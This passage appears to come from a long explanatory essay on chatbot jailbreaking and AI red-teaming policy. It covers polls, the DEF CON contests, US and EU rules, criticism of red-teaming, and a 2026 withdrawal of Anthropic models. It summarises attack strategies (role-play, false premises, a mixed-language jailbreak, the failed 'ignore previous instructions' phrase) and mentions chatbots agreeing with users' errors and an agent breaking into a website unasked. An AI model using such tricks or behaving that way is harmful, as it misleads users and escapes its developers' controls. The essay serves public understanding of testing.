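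Several interviewees disagreed with the early articles about which harms to emphasize. One said, "I don't think we care if an AI says racist things". He cared about whether a company that tries to stop its AI from doing something can succeed, and he wanted Sam Altman to stop believing that OpenAI had its systems under control. Another thought it hardly mattered if a chatbot was rude to someone who had been provoking it in private, but it mattered a great deal if an attack affected other people. He gave the example of a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories, which somebody had tricked into displaying gruesome pictures. He thought developers should not build some products until they found a fix for prompt injection.

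### What people want from companies and governments

Recent American polls find wide support for controlling AI more strictly. In March 2026, Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported on a national survey by Fathom, a non-profit group that works on AI governance. Nearly two-thirds of respondents used AI at least weekly. Forty per cent were excited about it, 23 per cent were concerned and 35 per cent were both. They wanted stronger oversight but were divided about how far regulation should go. (The headline's "guardrails" are rules for the industry, not limits on a chatbot's answers.)

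In a May 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 per cent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that only 44 per cent of American adults have at least some trust in their country to regulate AI effectively, while 47 per cent have little or none.

These polls cover AI as a whole, so the answers could reflect worries about jobs or schools as easily as worries about chatbots. In the Annenberg survey, 57 per cent expected AI to be good for medical research, but only 19 per cent for the economy and 17 per cent for mental health.

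The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked more directly about safety. Half of the Americans in its poll thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. That wording encourages agreement, since few people would defend improper safeguards. A majority thought either that nobody should develop "expert-level" AI or that developers should first confirm they can control it and make it safe. Fewer than one in ten fully supported developing it.

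Trying to jailbreak a chatbot can show that it is vulnerable, but it is hard to confirm that a chatbot is safe this way, because testers who fail may just have missed the right prompt. Governments nevertheless gave such testing a central place in their first policies on chatbots.

### The White House and the hackers

Jailbreaking's link to government policy is better documented than its link to public opinion. In May 2023, the Associated Press article *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) described plans for thousands of people to attack chatbots at the DEF CON hacker convention in August. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies had agreed to provide models.

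According to O'Brien, the idea caught officials' attention in March at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. Sven Cattell, who founded DEF CON's AI Village, and Austin Carson of the non-profit SeedAI helped run a workshop there in which community college students tried to hack an AI model. So press coverage of DAN doesn't appear to have been the direct cause. But the contest's lead coordinator, Rumman Chowdhury, presented it as an improvement on what jailbreakers were already doing. She described that as a "scattershot approach" in which someone found a fault, it went viral on Twitter, and the company might then fix it if it was bad enough or if the person who found it was influential.

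The White House endorsed the contest and helped design it. Alan Mislove, an official in its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the office had given the organisers technical advice. The contest drew on the risks in two government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a framework for managing AI risks. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, match each of the 21 challenges to one or more principles in the Blueprint, such as privacy or protection from discrimination.

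These challenges covered many more kinds of failure than the stories about DAN. Participants could try to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, invent a mountain range, claim to be human or make excuses for forced child labour. In one challenge, they had to show that a model had overcorrected by treating a question about a minority group differently from a similar question about a majority. Only a few of the challenges required what reporters would have recognised as a jailbreak.

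Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight models. They submitted 6,384 for grading, and the judges accepted 2,702. The organisers published the results in 2024, and ITPro Today reported on them. The table shows how often submissions succeeded in some categories.

| What the participant tried to get | Successful submissions |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
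| False geography | 61% |
| False statements about the law | 45% |
| Overcorrection | 40% |
| A claim that some group of people is less valuable | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

These figures are the percentages of participants' claimed successes that the judges accepted, not the models' error rates. Participants submitted a conversation only when they thought they had succeeded, so 76 per cent doesn't mean that the chatbots got three-quarters of sums wrong. The order of the categories is more informative than the numbers, and it suggests that participants found it much easier to get a chatbot to say something false than something hateful.

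Accounts of the contest conflict on whether role-play worked. ITPro Today reported that the models mostly resisted familiar tricks such as the evil twin, and that telling them to ignore previous instructions failed in all 580 tries. But the organisers' key findings, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), list role-play and requests for stories among the most successful strategies. Perhaps the models could detect well-known prompts but not new ones. The data would make this hard to check, because the organisers did not label the conversations by company, and some companies had supplied research models with little safety training while others had added extra layers of protection.

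The simplest strategy was to put something false in the question. When a participant asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, a chatbot described the country's large ore reserves, although Qatar produces little. This requires no hacking skills. The organisers pointed out that people often tell chatbots about themselves and their opinions, and so may accidentally steer them towards the answer they want to hear. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm their users' mistakes.

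The contest produced its strongest results on failures that can occur without a jailbreak, although O'Brien's headline had presented it as an effort to jailbreak ChatGPT. The US government had already made red-teaming part of its policy by the time those results came out.

### Red-teaming becomes a policy

In July 2023, a few weeks before the contest, the largest AI companies promised the White House that they would submit their models to outside scrutiny. Mislove described one of their commitments as "external security testing by independent experts". The promises were voluntary, and Fortune reported some worry that the companies wouldn't do enough.

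Mislove concluded in the month of the contest that it had demonstrated how outside red-teaming could be an effective way to find new risks. The organisers were still analysing the results, so the White House knew that thousands of people would queue up to attack chatbots, but it could not yet know how much they had found or whether the companies would fix it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, was less impressed by the state of the field. "This is computer security 30 years ago," he told the Associated Press.

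President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023. It used the term "red-teaming" eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order said testers usually use adversarial methods and often work with the developer in a controlled environment. They might look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, or ways to misuse the system.

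This definition would cover DAN, the biased programs Steven Piantadosi got ChatGPT to write, Sydney's declaration of love, and an agent that breaks into a website without being told to. The order required the Commerce Department and other agencies to develop guidelines for such tests, and companies building the most advanced systems to report their results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

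Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce those risks. The requirement has applied since August 2025 and is legally binding, unlike the American promises of 2023.

In practice, AI red-teaming was narrower than the American definition. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, sent people to DEF CON to ask what companies and researchers meant by the term. In the vast majority of conversations, they meant typing prompts into a language model. Security experts at the same convention had long used "red-teaming" for a different kind of test, which here would mean trying to break into the software around the model. Jailbreak stories may have helped to spread the narrow meaning, but it also spread for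 a more practical reason, which is that typing prompts takes few resources and outsiders can do it without special access.

### "Security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, gave the fullest early criticism. They studied public accounts of six red-teaming exercises, including the DEF CON contest and tests of GPT-4, Bing's chatbot and Claude, and surveyed the research literature. They objected that the executive order's definition of red-teaming didn't specify which risks testers should look for, who should take part, what resources they should have or what should happen to the results.

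These gaps affected what the exercises could find. Testers with little time tended to return to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so more difficult risks could go untested. Specialists chose different risks and explored them in more detail. There was no reporting standard, and the public saw examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. One company published a set of 38,961 attacks, while others withheld their findings, sometimes because the tests concerned national security.

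Feffer and colleagues accepted that red-teaming can be valuable, but objected that companies and officials were using it to answer every concern about safety. They said this came close to "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures the audience. They could judge only what companies had disclosed, and some companies may have tested much more thoroughly in private. A year later, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) described red-teaming as originally an exercise in critical thinking about a whole plan or system, and argued that AI testers had reduced it to a search for technical flaws in models.

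DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a report that the DEF CON hacker convention produced with the University of Chicago, titled its chapter on AI "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". The *Almanack* states that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure".

The chapter's main contributor was Cattell, who had helped to start the 2023 contest. He argued that the public can't properly test a model unless its makers clearly state what it is supposed to do, and that no company, however large, could test every possible use. He wanted AI companies to copy the disclosure programmes of ordinary software companies, in which outsiders report flaws after release and the company has to deal with them. In his view, AI security aims to make breaking a system expensive and any success short-lived, because nobody can make a system unbreakable.

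### A contest without trophies for jailbreaks

Cattell and his colleagues had tried this approach at the 2024 convention. Participants attacked a single open model, OLMo, instead of eight famous chatbots. OLMo came with a model card, a document describing what it could and couldn't do. According to the card, for example, the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single bad answer would not contradict that, so to win a prize, a participant had to show that the model failed more often than the card indicated. Nearly 500 people took part, and 48 of them shared $7,850.

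The grand prize went to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at CSET. By his account, he started with a jailbreak that combined several languages with a request for computer code, which earned him a small bounty. An organiser then explained the difference between a vulnerability and a flaw, and he realised that he was supposed to look for problems in the model's documentation more than in the model itself. When he asked OLMo about laws that didn't exist, it readily summarised them. The judges wanted 20 different prompts before they would accept that this was a general problem. As a result, the model card gained a warning that the model might accidentally give professional advice and could not replace a qualified person.

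His winning entry needed no trick, and it exposed a fault that could hurt a well-meaning user, such as a lawyer preparing a case. But the result was a sentence in a document, and OLMo presumably went on inventing laws, so the exercise let people know more about the model without fixing it.

### The case for testing anyway

Defenders of red-teaming claim less for it than the White House did in 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told O'Brien that outsiders would need to assess AI systems before and after release, that red-teaming was one way to do this, and that everybody needed practice. Chowdhury argued that a company's own experts will overlook problems that people with other backgrounds would notice. She had experienced such a problem herself when someone looked her up with an early version of Bing's chatbot, and it speculated about her love of shoes and commented on her appearance.

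Others defend it because of its timing. Cem Anil, a researcher at Anthropic, said in 2024 that language models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so developers should find the weaknesses in their safety methods while mistakes still did little harm.

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges that people have good reason to be sceptical about how well current red-teaming works. It recommends testing whole products by imitating real attacks, not only checking how a model scores on a list of prompts. This partly addresses the sceptics' concerns, because a model that behaves well by itself may fail when a company connects it to email or the web.

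Cattell and the defenders of red-teaming disagree less than the title of his chapter suggests. He would keep red-teaming as part of a company's "best efforts" before release and rely on disclosure programmes for whatever it misses. Officials who hoped that a test could certify a model as safe have the most to lose from this debate.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, days after launching them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had used national security export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access.

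The order required Anthropic to suspend access only for foreign nationals, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the directive by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) added that this included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it cut off all of them.

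Accounts of the government's reasons differ in how specific they are:

- SiliconANGLE reported that the order cited urgent security concerns about the models.
- A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to issues with the release had led to the controls. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also reported that the two sides were discussing how to fix the vulnerabilities.
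- Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, wrote that the department had imposed the restrictions over concerns that the models were "susceptible to jailbreaking" and that people could use them for malicious purposes.

Jailbreaks probably played a part. Asokan names them directly, and the official's complaint fits, since a jailbreak is one kind of vulnerability that a company might be slow to fix. But there are other kinds, and the official blamed Anthropic's response as well as the models, so this evidence doesn't show that the government withdrew the models simply because someone had jailbroken them.

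Barring foreigners also fits the jailbreak explanation only loosely. A prompt that gets a model to help with a cyberattack works equally well for an American, so the restriction would not have fixed the fault. It makes more sense if officials mainly feared that foreign governments or criminals would exploit the fault.

These models were also not unusually easy to jailbreak by industry standards. Fable 5 resisted jailbreaking in FAR.AI's July comparison, while two competitors did not. Anthropic may have strengthened its defences between June and July, so this doesn't show that the government's concern in June was baseless. But it does suggest that officials were considering more than how easily a model could be jailbroken. A government may worry more about a powerful model that is hard to jailbreak than a weaker one that is easy to jailbreak, if the powerful one could do far more damage.

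On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department was lifting the restrictions. Anthropic is unlikely to have made its models impossible to jailbreak in 18 days, so the department must have accepted less than that.
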